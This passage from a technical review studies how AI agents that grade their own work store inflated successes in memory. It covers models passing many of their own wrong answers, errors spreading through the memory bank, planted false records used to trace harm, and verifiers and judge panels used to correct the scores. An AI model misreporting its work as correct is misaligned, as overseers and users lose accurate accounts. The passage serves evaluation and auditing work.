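The copy probabilities nevertheless contained much of the information needed to predict the share of mostly false stores. The researchers replaced each model with a program that drew its answers from the measured curve. When they fitted the curve on half of the topics and simulated the other half, the predicted share was off by seven or eight percentage points on average. A curve fitted on three topics was much less accurate and underestimated the share for four of the five models.

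There is a simple threshold when false records are rare. Each step, the agent retrieves a given false record with probability $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of records it reads. If the other records are true, it copies the false one with probability $c(1/k)$. Each false record therefore produces about $k\,c(1/k)/n$ new ones per step. To keep its share of a store that gains one record per step, it has to produce $1/n$, so false records spread if

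$$c(1/k) > \frac{1}{k}.$$

With eight records, the threshold is 1/8. If a model follows a single false record against seven true ones more than one time in eight, the share of false records will grow on average.

Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on real facts, the capitals of 36 places, with another capital planted as the false answer. The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. But if nearly all the runs moved in the same direction, always guessing that direction would have done about as well.

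The models repeated false answers less often when they knew the subject better. When all eight records were false, they repeated the false answer 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. They always repeated it for the invented companies. The results for the invented companies therefore overstate how readily a model copies errors about things it already knows, though they may be close to the truth for a company's private data.

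The paper has weaknesses that affect all of these results. The code and data will be made public only after the paper is accepted, so other researchers cannot yet check them. Runs on the same topic also tend to end alike whichever model is used, so the 220 runs provide less evidence than 220 independent runs would. The researchers acknowledge this and report many failed predictions of their own, including an earlier claim about the order of the models, which did not hold when they went from three topics to 44.

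### Early corrections and agreement filters

If the first few answers matter most, corrections should help more when they come early. Chen and colleagues gave each run 15 true records, either at the beginning, spread evenly, or at the end. When stores started out 90% false, 20% ended mostly false with early corrections, 33% with evenly spread ones, and 40% with late ones. Without corrections, 47% ended mostly false.

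These percentages come from only 15 runs each, and an accidental repeat changed two of them by one run. The order was the same in a larger experiment with 220 runs per schedule. With 45 true records, the final false share averaged 0.59 of the highest possible share for early corrections, 0.67 for evenly spaced ones and 0.77 for late ones.

Dilution explains part of this. Adding fifteen true records to a store of ten reduces the share of false records from 90% to 36%, but adding them to a store of 160 reduces it only to 82%. Early corrections also change what the agent reads for the rest of the run. For a text-to-SQL agent, it would therefore be better to check the first few queries of a new type than to spend the same effort on a large old store. However, the experiment depends on a reliable source of true records, which a label-free agent does not have.

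Another intervention was a filter that needed no outside information. The agent stored an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records it had just read. This helped all five models when the store started mostly true and harmed all five when it started mostly false. In a repeat with a mostly false starting store, three models' stores ended on average 73%, 75% and 93% false without the filter, and all three ended 99% false with it.

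The filter had rejected the corrections. Something similar could happen in the shop's database once the bank holds several queries that count orders instead of customers. An agreement filter would then discard a correct query with `DISTINCT` because it disagrees with the stored ones. The researchers point out that this filter is crude and that filters in real systems often use other signals too, so the result may not apply to those.

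Two further interventions did little. Labels showing where each record came from lowered the number of mostly false stores in only two of five models. The labels helped reliably only when they were related to the truth. With scrambled labels, which carried no information, the stores ended up closer to those with misleading labels than to those with accurate ones. The other intervention replaced one of the eight records with the agent's previous answer. When the store started mostly true, this helped or made no difference in four of five models, but the result was weaker on one of the three topics. When the store started mostly false, four models did about the same and one did worse.

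### The effect of the retrieval rule

All of these experiments used random retrieval, which few real agents use, so Chen and colleagues also tested retrieval by text similarity, with two models and ten topics. When 10% of the records were false at the start, the proportion of stores that ended mostly false fell from 53% with random retrieval to 3% with similarity retrieval. When 90% were false at the start, it rose from 93% to 100%.

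Retrieving records by similarity made the starting majority more likely to win. In a preliminary check, the agent retrieved the same eight records at every step, because the question never changed and new records did not displace the old ones. Random retrieval occasionally gave the minority a chance. Similarity could not favour the correct records either, because the question did not contain the number on which the records disagreed.

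The researchers then fixed some of the eight places and filled the rest at random. Of the stores that started mostly true, 45% ended mostly false with no places fixed, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with eight. The overall trend fits the explanation, but the rise between four and six places contradicted a prediction the researchers had made in advance. Each setting had 20 runs, so that rise is a difference of one run.

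The text-to-SQL agent falls somewhere between these two cases. It retrieves by similarity, but its questions vary, so it retrieves different records. The percentages from either experiment are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, but an early error could still remain among the closest matches.

### When new memories replace old ones

A store that can delete records has no permanent majority. Yang and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues cite as the closest contrast to their own, analyse a memory with a fixed number of slots. At each step, a clean slot becomes erroneous with probability at most $u$, and an erroneous slot becomes clean with probability at least $v$. If these probabilities are exact, the erroneous share $E$ settles when the flows in both directions are equal:

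$$(1-E)\,u = E\,v, \qquad E = \frac{u}{u+v}.$$

For example, if 5% of clean slots become erroneous at each step and 15% of erroneous slots recover, a quarter of the slots will be erroneous in the long run. With four slots per task, as in RoMeRL, that is one slot per task on average. This long-run share doesn't depend on the starting state, unlike in the append-only store.

A memory is "erroneous" here if it is caught in the Memory-Reward Trap, so its answer may still be correct. Yang and colleagues did not estimate the two probabilities, because this would require running the same tasks with and without each memory. The formula therefore describes what would happen at given rates, not a measured result.

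It can still show what replacement would do for a self-graded bank, though this goes beyond what the paper tested. Suppose that the agent overwrites a share $h$ of its trusted memories at each step, chosen without regard to whether they are right, and that a share $q$ of the replacements is wrong. Then $u = hq$ and $v = h(1-q)$, so

$$E = \frac{hq}{hq + h(1-q)} = q.$$

The replacement rate cancels out, so faster turnover removes an old mistake sooner, but the bank still ends up exactly as corrupt as the new answers coming in. To do better, the agent would have to replace wrong memories more often than right ones, which requires some information about which are which. If the new answers depend on what the agent reads, $q$ changes with the corruption, and the result is again the feedback model of Asadolahi and colleagues.

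### Which model fits which agent

| | Asadolahi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Many different questions | One question, repeated | Repeated tasks, a few slots each |
| Grading | Self-grades with measured leniency | None | Rewards from task outcomes |
| Old records | Kept | Kept | Replaced |
| Role of chance | Averaged out | Decides many runs | Averaged out |
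| Long-run result | Usually one level of corruption | Mostly true or mostly false | One level, set by two rates |

The feedback model is suited to estimating the average corruption in a large bank of varied tasks. Its inputs are an error rate, a leniency, a sensitivity and a coupling, and the coupling is the hardest to measure properly. The repeated-question experiment is more relevant when nearly the same task recurs and the agent can copy the old answer outright. The slot model applies to a memory of fixed size, if someone can estimate how often entries go bad and recover.

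A real bank may combine the first two. Questions about customer counts mostly retrieve other questions about customer counts, so each type of question has something like its own small store. An overall corruption of 0.42 could then mean that about 42% of the trusted memories are wrong for every type of question, or that the agent is nearly always right about revenue and nearly always wrong about customers. Neither the feedback model nor the bank's average shows which case holds, though the first few customer queries the agent stored may well have determined it.

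## Testing whether self-graded memory helps a given agent

The share of answers that a self-grader passes is a poor guide to whether the memory helps. Asadolahi and colleagues found that their text-to-SQL agent passed 76% of its wrong answers (leniency) and 90% of its right ones (sensitivity). At those rates, it would pass about 84% of all its answers if 54% were right, and about 82% if only 40% were right.

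An audit has to start with true labels for some of the stored episodes, which show how reliable the agent's grades are. To find out whether the memory improves the answers, the developer also has to run the agent with the memory removed or changed.

### Labelling a sample of episodes

The sample should be drawn at random from the whole bank, including episodes marked as failures. Leniency is the share of all wrong answers that passed, so a sample of trusted memories alone isn't enough to measure it.

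For the shop's database, an analyst could write a query for each sampled question before seeing the agent's query or its grade, then compare the two queries' results. Even if they match, the analyst should read the agent's query, because a faulty query can return the right number by luck.

To estimate a leniency near 0.3 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, the analyst needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.05^2} \approx 323$$

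wrong episodes. If the agent errs 46% of the time, that means labelling about 700 episodes. If it errs only 10% of the time, it means about 3,200. A margin of 0.10 takes a quarter as many.

Estimating bank corruption alone takes less work, because the analyst can skip the episodes marked as failures. If corruption is near 0.42, about 370 trusted memories are enough to estimate it to within 0.05, and 94 are enough to estimate it to within 0.10.

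The analyst's mistakes matter most when the agent is usually right. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the true leniency is 0.30 and the sensitivity is 0.90. If the analyst wrongly marks 5% of the right answers as wrong, 45 right answers are counted along with the 100 wrong ones. The grader passed most of those 45, so the measured leniency is 0.49. It is worth having a second person check every episode that the grader passed and the analyst rejected.

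### Weighting errors by reuse

Since a wrong memory does harm only when the agent retrieves it, the audit should count frequently used memories more heavily. Asadolahi and colleagues define a reuse count $n_i$, the number of times that memory $i$ reaches the agent as an influential example. A corruption rate weighted by reuse is then

$$p_{\text{reuse}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{trusted and wrong}} n_i}{\sum_{\text{trusted}} n_i}.$$

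If 20 of 100 trusted memories are wrong, the ordinary corruption is 20%. But if the agent retrieved each wrong memory nine times and each right one four times, the weighted corruption is 180 out of 500 retrievals, or 36%.

This is easy to estimate if the agent logs its retrievals. The analyst picks random lines from the log, instead of random episodes from the bank, and labels the trusted memory on each line. Frequently used memories come up more often, and each has to be labeled only once. It also helps to report the result separately for each common type of question.

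### Four controls

Labels show how many bad memories the agent sees, but not what it would have done without them. Each control below isolates a different part of memory's effect.

| Control | What the developer changes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Removes the memory, keeps the model, prompts and tools | The net effect of the memory |
| Neutral memory | Keeps the memory system, fills it with generic content | The effect of what the agent learned |
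| True scores | Keeps the memory, replaces self-grades with true labels | The harm done by wrong grades |
| Extra attempts | Spends the cost of the memory on repeated tries | Whether the memory is worth its cost |

Asadolahi and colleagues found that self-graded memory raised accuracy only slightly over having no memory, by 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs with different question orders. The paper gives no confidence interval for this gain. Its intervals for the difference between self-graded and corrected scores extend about 1.7 points in each direction. If the interval for the gain over no memory is at least as wide, chance could explain most or all of that gain.

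*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) reports a clearer improvement on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. With the same GPT-4.1 model and reasoning loop, the agent completed 69.6% of tasks without guidelines and 73.2% when it could read guidelines drawn from earlier attempts on separate training tasks.

A memory system can also change an agent's behaviour just by adding instructions and text to its prompt. To measure this, *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares a base agent, the same agent with a neutral starting memory, and the same agent with the memory it had built up. All three use the same model, tools, tasks, random seeds and budget. On four models, the neutral memory made no measurable difference, so any later gain must have come from what the agent had added to its memory.

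The control with true scores requires a label for every episode, so it is practical only on a test set with known answers. A developer can run the whole loop with true scores, which also measures their effect on everything the agent later writes. Or they can correct the scores in a finished bank, which measures only the effect on the next answer. Both methods leave the wrong answers in the bank, where they may still mislead the agent. Using an error-free version of the bank, like the one Xiong and colleagues built for the driving agent, removes those too.

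Extra attempts are a demanding control because many agents improve when they can try again. Ouyang and colleagues used this control to test ReasoningBank on 187 shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without memory, the agent succeeded on 39.0% of the tasks in one attempt, and on 42.2% when it made five attempts and the same model picked the best one. With ReasoningBank, it succeeded on 49.7% in a single attempt. This probably also took less computation than the five attempts, since writing a few lessons takes less work than making four more attempts.

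However, the model that picked the best of the five attempts may have chosen badly. A stronger selector would make retries look better, but an agent without labels would have no easy way to get one.

Whole-loop comparisons need several runs with different task orders. In Chen and colleagues' repeated-question experiment, stores that started with the same mix of true and false entries could end up almost entirely true or almost entirely false, so the result of a single run may depend more on luck than on the memory.

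### Why hard questions confuse the comparison

If the retrieval log shows that the agent errs more often after reading wrong memories, the memories may have misled it, or a confusing database could have caused both the old mistakes and the new ones. The same two explanations are possible for the coupling measured on the text-to-SQL agent.

Statisticians call such a shared cause a *confounder*, and it can also make a memory look better than it is. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives an example from household tasks. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves old episodes that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right action. The memory appears to cause the success, although the agent could have worked out what to do from the task alone.

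A developer can compare questions of similar difficulty only if they have recorded what makes a question difficult. Withholding memories at random avoids this problem. After the text-to-SQL agent retrieves its four episodes, a program could replace one of them with the fifth-closest episode half the time. The choice doesn't depend on the database or the question, so the questions in the two groups are equally hard on average. If the agent's true accuracy differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the memory caused the difference.

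The analyst then compares the groups separately for right and wrong memories. For the invented agent whose regression gave a false coupling of 0.57, random withholding would show no effect, because the agent ignores the withheld episodes. This comparison also avoids the Memory-Reward Trap that Yang and colleagues describe.

The method needs a lot of data. With four memories and a true coupling of 0.38, replacing a trusted wrong memory with a right one would lower the error rate by 9.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a developer needs about 430 questions in each group, counting only those where the memory being tested is trusted but wrong.

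On a test set, running each question with and without memory from the same frozen bank is more efficient than randomly withholding memory, because each question is its own control. Random withholding suits a live agent better, since it answers each question only once. In both cases, the analyst has to score the answers against true labels, because a self-grader might well pass the errors that the memory caused.

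Testing only on ordinary tasks may also miss some of the harm. In *The Trap of Trajectory*, the memory system A-Mem raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%. On tasks chosen to contain a misleading pattern with an unrecorded cause, A-Mem also increased how often the model relied on the pattern, from 7.3% to 61.8%. Some increase is unsurprising, since an agent without memory has fewer such patterns to pick up.

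### Planting an error and following it

Withholding a memory shows only how much it matters. To trace how it affects an agent's later steps, researchers plant a known error in a copy of the memory and check each step that follows.

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this with an assistant that answers questions about long conversations containing text and images. They started from questions the assistant answered correctly. In one experiment, they rewrote the relevant record to state a plausible but false value. As a control, they reordered the same record's sentences without changing any facts. They then checked whether the error was still in memory at the end of the conversation, whether the assistant retrieved the record, whether it quoted the record as evidence, and whether its answer was wrong.

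Of 133 such distortions, 80% were still in memory at the end. The assistant answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% under the control edit. In 97% of those wrong answers, it cited the distorted record as evidence.

The harm depended heavily on what else the memory contained. A distortion raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image held the right information, but by only 10 points when one did.

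The control edit was important because rerunning a conversation can change an answer by chance. Of 267 answers that went wrong after a planted error of any kind, 209 became right when Jiang and colleagues restored the missing or altered fact. Another 55 changed by chance or also went wrong under the control edit. Without these checks, they would have overcounted the failures caused by planted errors by about a quarter.

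They also asked the model to diagnose its own answers by tracing each fact back through the memory. When it wasn't told whether its answer was correct, it reported no error in two thirds of the distortions. When told the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to its reading of the record, because the record seemed to support the answer. Self-diagnosis can therefore fail for much the same reason as self-grading, since the model checks its answer against the memory that caused the mistake.

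Diagnosis and repair still raised a small model's overall accuracy on 1,711 questions from 72.7% to 75.6%. They fixed 94 wrong answers but broke 44 right ones, so testing only on questions the model first got wrong would have nearly doubled the apparent benefit. The researchers discarded each repair after its question, so they did not measure whether repairs help or harm later answers.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, studied how long a planted error lasts. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each and, at the third turn, replaced the assistant's answer with either a correct answer or a nearly identical one containing a false claim. The false claim could then affect later turns if the assistant stored it in memory or if the user, played by another model, based the next question on it. They ran each conversation with the error entering through neither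 route, through memory only, through the next question only, and through both. Comparing the four runs separates the effects of the two routes.

One turn after the error, the false claim affected ordinary answers more often when it had entered through both routes than through neither, by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for OLMo3-7B. The difference gradually fell to 4 and 7 points, respectively, by the twelfth turn after the error.

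Part of this decline is probably due to the conversation moving on to other subjects. When the researchers asked directly about the false claim, the effect at the next turn was 94 and 77 points, and it generally lasted longer than in ordinary answers. An auditor should therefore ask questions whose answers depend on the planted fact, instead of waiting for one to come up.

The memory route had a longer-lasting effect than the question route. In a repair experiment with the Qwen model, restoring a clean memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, correcting only the conversation removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%.

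The decay also depended on the type of memory. In the main experiment, the assistant rewrote its memory after every turn, which gave the error many chances to disappear. When it stored each turn as a separate entry, the error stayed in memory. The text-to-SQL agent's bank is much closer to this second design, so its mistakes may last far longer. Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the assistant had stored the error, 125 for one model and 120 for the other, so their figures don't measure how often mistakes enter memory.

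### Applying the method to self-graded episodes

Neither study tested self-graded scores. The records were facts from conversations, with no success label, and the models in Xiao's experiment were small, so the effect sizes don't carry over to an agent that copies SQL queries. The experimental method still applies, and it is reasonable to expect that an agent will often treat a false record as evidence if nothing else in its memory contradicts it.

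For the text-to-SQL agent, a developer could make three copies of the bank that differ only in the Austrian episode. One copy holds the query without `DISTINCT` and a score of 1, another holds the same query with a score of 0, and a third holds the correct query with a score of 1. The agent then answers the same set of similar questions with each copy.

If the faulty query causes more errors than the correct one when both have a score of 1, the stored answer is doing harm. If the faulty query causes fewer errors with a score of 0 than with a score of 1, the planner is responding to the score. To see whether the mistake is likely to spread, the developer can also count how many of the new queries omit `DISTINCT`, and how many of those the grader passes and the agent stores.

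The labelled sample is a good source of errors to plant, because it contains wrong answers that the agent's own grader passed. These are more realistic than errors a researcher makes up.

### Gains from self-judged memory

The best evidence in favour of self-graded memory comes from ReasoningBank. The agent began with an empty bank and received the tasks one after another. Ouyang and colleagues report the following success rates on WebArena (684 tasks) and SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs:

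| Model | Benchmark | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-Bench-Verified | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-Bench-Verified | 54.0% | 57.4% |

Chance alone might explain the smallest WebArena gain, but it is unlikely to explain gains in all five comparisons. The agent also needed fewer steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, the average fell from 9.7 to 8.3.

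Lessons from episodes judged as failures contributed to the gain. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from apparent successes only, and 49.7% of the time with lessons from apparent failures as well.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much the judge's accuracy matters. On the shopping tasks, they replaced the real judge with simulated judges that gave the true label with a set probability and the opposite label otherwise. Success rates were highest with true labels and similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%. At the agent's success rate of about 50%, those accuracies correspond to bank corruption of roughly 30% to 10%, so about three times as much corruption made little difference to the success rate.

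The simulated mistakes were random, whereas a real judge's mistakes often follow a pattern. If a judge randomly mislabels three in ten attempts, the bank will usually contain both good and bad lessons about a given kind of task. But if it passes every query that counts orders instead of customers, the bank may contain no correct example of counting customers. A more realistic test would keep the overall accuracy at 70% but concentrate the mistakes in a few types of task.

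Wrong labels may also harm ReasoningBank less than they harm a bank of old queries. Its lessons are general, and an attempt with the wrong label can still yield sensible advice. Its prompt also has the agent discuss at every step whether to use each lesson, which may reduce coupling. Ouyang and colleagues do not test either explanation.

### When self-graded memory is worth having

The condition for a net benefit follows from the linear model of coupling. Let $e_n$ be the error rate without memory and $x$ the share of retrieved memories that are trusted but wrong. With the clean-memory error rate $e_0$ and the coupling $\kappa$ as before, memory reduces errors if $e_0 + \kappa x < e_n$, or

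$$x < \frac{e_n - e_0}{\kappa}.$$

Suppose an agent errs 48% of the time without memory and would err 40% of the time with an error-free memory. If the coupling is 0.3, memory helps as long as less than about 27% of what the agent retrieves is trusted but wrong. The developer should estimate the coupling from random withholding or paired runs.

The numerator is large when similar tasks recur and a good old answer makes the new one easier, but it can also be close to zero. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, finds that explicit memory gives clear gains only in some settings, and that strong agents that just read a long context remain highly competitive. If even a memory with true scores does no better than such an agent, or than extra attempts using the same compute, a better grader won't make the memory worthwhile.

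The share of wrong memories stays low when the agent already gets most tasks right, or when the grader can see whether the task succeeded. Asadolahi and colleagues similarly say that self-graded memory can help where looking right is a good sign of being right. It is safer still when the grader's mistakes are scattered across many kinds of task, because the agent can find correct examples alongside the wrong ones.

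If an agent fails the test with self-grades but passes it with true scores, its memory is useful in principle. The gap between the two results is the most the agent could gain from correcting the scores.

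## Choosing a check and correcting the stored scores

Rescaling is the simplest way to correct inflated scores, but it only corrects their average. If an audit shows that 42% of an agent's trusted memories are wrong, a developer could make the average accurate by lowering every success from 1 to 0.58. The Austrian query with `DISTINCT` and the one without it would then both score 0.58, so the agent would still have no reason to prefer the right one.

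Asadolahi and colleagues prove this in general. A rescaling rule computes a new score $g(Q_i)$ from the old score alone, so two memories with equal scores will still have equal scores afterward, even if one is right and the other wrong. If the rule also keeps unequal scores in order, an agent that retrieves its highest-scoring memories will retrieve the same ones as before. Rescaling can still make an agent rely less on its memory as a whole, which may help if it relies on that memory too much.

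On 50 factual memories, the agent's self-grades had a rank correlation of −0.08 with the truth. Rescaling the grades by subtracting the mean, stretching the scale or squashing it left the correlation unchanged. A rule fitted to the true labels, which a label-free agent wouldn't have, raised it to only 0.08. That is the original value with its sign reversed, so the fitted rule probably just reversed the ranking. Only four of the 50 answers appear to have been right, so all these correlations are imprecise.

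To separate the two Austrian queries, a correction needs information about each memory that its score doesn't contain.

### What makes a check useful

That information has to come from a verifier. Let $V_i$ be the verifier's score for memory $i$ and $\nu_i = V_i - U_i$ its error. The error of the self-grade is $b_i = r_i - U_i$. Asadolahi and colleagues assume that the verifier's score correlates strongly with the truth, $U_i$, and that its error correlates only weakly with the inflation, $b_i$. They call this the *Error-Independence Assumption*.

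The second condition matters because a verifier can be fairly accurate on average and still pass the same wrong answers as the self-grader. To see how much this costs, suppose the correction moves each stored score part of the way towards the verifier's score:

$$Q' = Q - \alpha\,(Q - V), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

The stored score starts as the self-grade, so subtracting the true value from both sides gives the remaining inflation,

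$$b' = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\,\nu.$$

We can split the verifier's error into a part that echoes the inflation and a part that is unrelated to it, $\nu = \beta b + \eta$. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the verifier repeats 80% of the inflation. Substituting this gives

$$b' = \bigl(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\bigr)\,b + \alpha\,\eta,$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(b') = \bigl(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\bigr)^2 \operatorname{Var}(b) + \alpha^2 \operatorname{Var}(\eta).$$

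The variance measures how uneven the inflation is, which is the part that rescaling cannot fix. A larger step $\alpha$ removes more of the old inflation but adds more of the verifier's noise. At the best step, the correction removes a share

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{(1-\beta)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\eta)/\operatorname{Var}(b)}$$

of the variance, as long as that step isn't larger than 1.

If the inflation variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.2, a verifier that echoes 5% of the inflation can remove $0.9025/1.1025$, or 82%, of the inflation variance, while one that echoes 80% can remove only $0.04/0.24$, or 17%.

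Asadolahi and colleagues prove that the correction makes things worse at every step size if $\beta$ is at least 1, meaning that the verifier reproduces the inflation in full. They describe their criterion as a necessary condition for correcting inflation, but the proof doesn't establish that. A verifier that reproduces 80% of the inflation can still help a little, so weak correlation is desirable but not strictly necessary.

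The error correlation is also hard to interpret, because both errors are calculated by subtracting the same true value. Suppose half of the answers in a bank are right, and the self-grader and the verifier each grade every answer by tossing a coin. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.5 even though neither influences the other, because both errors tend to be lower when an answer is right and higher when it is wrong.

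A developer can avoid this problem by looking only at wrong answers. If the verifier passes wrong answers more often when the self-grader also passed them, the two share mistakes. If the rate is the same whether the self-grader passed or rejected them, the verifier's wrong passes don't depend on the self-grader's. According to Asadolahi and colleagues, we can expect equal rates when the verifier reads evidence that is linked to the model's internal computation only through whether the answer is right.

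### Comparing verifiers on one bank

Asadolahi and colleagues tested several verifiers on the bank of 300 factual memories from Claude Haiku 4.5, in which 129 of the 144 trusted memories were wrong:

- Resampling had the same model answer again and checked whether its answers agreed.
- A second call to the same model acted as an adversarial judge.
- Three sizes of GPT-5.4 regraded the answers from their own knowledge, separately and as a panel.
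- An evidence verifier retrieved outside information and judged the answer against it.

The same correction was then applied using each verifier, and it could lower a score but never raise one. Before the correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Verifier | Correlation with truth | Correlation of errors | Stored score and truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
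| Resampling | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Adversarial judge, same model | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Panel of the three, averaged | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Evidence retrieval | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Answer key | 1.00 | – | 0.97 |

The larger GPT-5.4 models' grades matched the truth more closely than the smallest model's did, but their errors were also more like the self-grader's. Using the largest model as the verifier improved the stored scores a little, while using the smallest made them worse. Evidence retrieval was far better than every other verifier except the answer key.

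Subtracting the same truth value from both scores explains only a small part of the error correlations here. The original correlation of 0.22 suggests that about 16 of the 300 answers were right, so the truth varies little across this bank. A verifier that guessed at random would therefore have an error correlation of only about 0.1. The smallest GPT-5.4 model looks much like such a verifier, but the two larger ones, with error correlations of 0.31 and 0.32, seem to share mistakes with Haiku.

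The comparison supports using outside evidence more strongly than it supports the criterion. Ranking the verifiers only by their correlation with the truth would also have put evidence retrieval first and GPT-5.4-nano last. Resampling had the lowest error correlation but gained little, because its results were only weakly related to the truth. To isolate the effect of shared errors, researchers would need to compare two verifiers that are about equally accurate, only one of which makes the same mistakes as the self-grader.

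Asadolahi and colleagues also selected a verifier on two of their three runs and measured its benefit on the remaining one. Each time, they chose evidence retrieval and it performed best. Its lead was so large that almost any sensible selection rule would have chosen it.

### Why adding judges helps so little

A panel of judges can correct individual mistakes only if the judges make different ones. On the Haiku bank, the errors of the two strongest GPT-5.4 judges had a correlation of 0.69. Even when the three judges were weighted to fit the true labels, their combined score had a correlation of only 0.42 with those labels.

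*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect on a larger panel of nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people.

If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes are worth about as much as

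$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine panel members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. An agent that saved only unanimously approved answers would therefore still save quite a few mistakes.

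Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different companies and about 0.44 between judges from the same company, and each of the three most correlated pairs came from two different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, except for one unstable method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

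Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagreed with the majority of people wasn't always clearly wrong. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also found about two effective votes when judges chose the better of two chatbot replies. These are all classification or preference tasks, and the judges included older models such as GPT-4o, so the correlation could differ for SQL or newer models. The two reviewers in Execute–Distill–Verify, for instance, seemed to make nearly unrelated mistakes.

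A panel is still useful when a developer doesn't know which judge is best. Finding out requires labelled answers, which the developer can also use to measure whether adding another judge helps.

### How close evidence comes to an answer key

Evidence retrieval lowered the scores of 123 trusted memories in the Haiku bank, all of them wrong, and left the 15 correct ones alone. Of the 21 memories still trusted, six were wrong, so bank corruption fell from 90% to 29%. When Asadolahi and colleagues instead lowered the scores of 123 trusted memories at random, about 13 of the 15 correct ones were no longer trusted.

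The answer key would have removed those last six mistakes. Its correlation is 0.97 instead of 1 because the correction only lowers scores, so it couldn't raise the score of the one correct answer that the self-grader had apparently rejected. The evidence verifier came close to the best result this kind of correction could achieve.

This is less surprising given the task. A document that confirms the right answer to a factual question usually contains that answer, so the verifier is almost looking it up. An agent that can look up the answer after responding could also do so before responding, and might then make far fewer mistakes. Asadolahi and colleagues did not compare looking it up before with looking it up after. There is no such document for the manager's question about Austrian customers, because the answer exists only as the result of a correct query.

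Reports and spreadsheets fall in between, because their source files contain the facts but not the finished answer. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each task in a set of long office tasks ten times, then check its own attempts against the source files. One part of the system investigated claims the attempts disagreed on, and another looked for evidence against claims they shared.

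The second part was necessary because the values that attempts agreed on were often wrong. On a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

The full system, which could also revise the chosen attempt, raised the average score on five benchmarks from 47.2 to 53.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the system could only choose among the attempts, the model achieved about half of the gain with the files and tools but without VeriHarness's checking procedure. A model can therefore check its own work usefully when it has evidence, but it also needs guidance on what to check.

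In about 70% of the shared errors that the model failed to catch, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. In the shop's database, the equivalent would be confirming that the query selects the right country and year without checking whether it counts each customer once. Zhang and colleagues used the results of the checks to choose and revise an answer, so they did not test whether such checks would improve stored scores.

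### How precise a check has to be

Many checks that take little compute detect only some errors. If such a check finds nothing wrong with a query, this is only weak evidence that the query is correct, so the agent should leave the query's score unchanged. If the check flags the query, the agent can lower the score. Whether this helps depends on the check's *precision* $\rho$, the share of flagged memories that are wrong.

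Let $g$ be the average gain from demoting a wrong memory and $h$ the average loss from demoting a right one. The expected effect of acting on a flag is

$$\rho\,g - (1-\rho)\,h,$$

which is positive when

$$\rho > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

If the gain from a rightful demotion equals the loss from a wrongful one, more than half of the flagged memories must be wrong for demoting them to help overall. If a wrongful demotion does four times as much harm as a rightful one does good, the threshold is 0.8. The threshold doesn't depend on the share of errors that the check finds, but a check that finds few errors can bring only a small total benefit.

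Asadolahi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, which assumes that gain and loss are equal. This can go wrong. In their factual bank, about 110 of the 123 randomly demoted memories were wrong, so even random demotion had a precision of about 89%, but it lowered the correlation between scores and truth from 0.22 to 0.06 because it removed most of the few correct memories. This correlation doesn't directly measure the agent's later performance, which is what the threshold concerns, but an agent with two correct examples left would probably do worse than one with 15.

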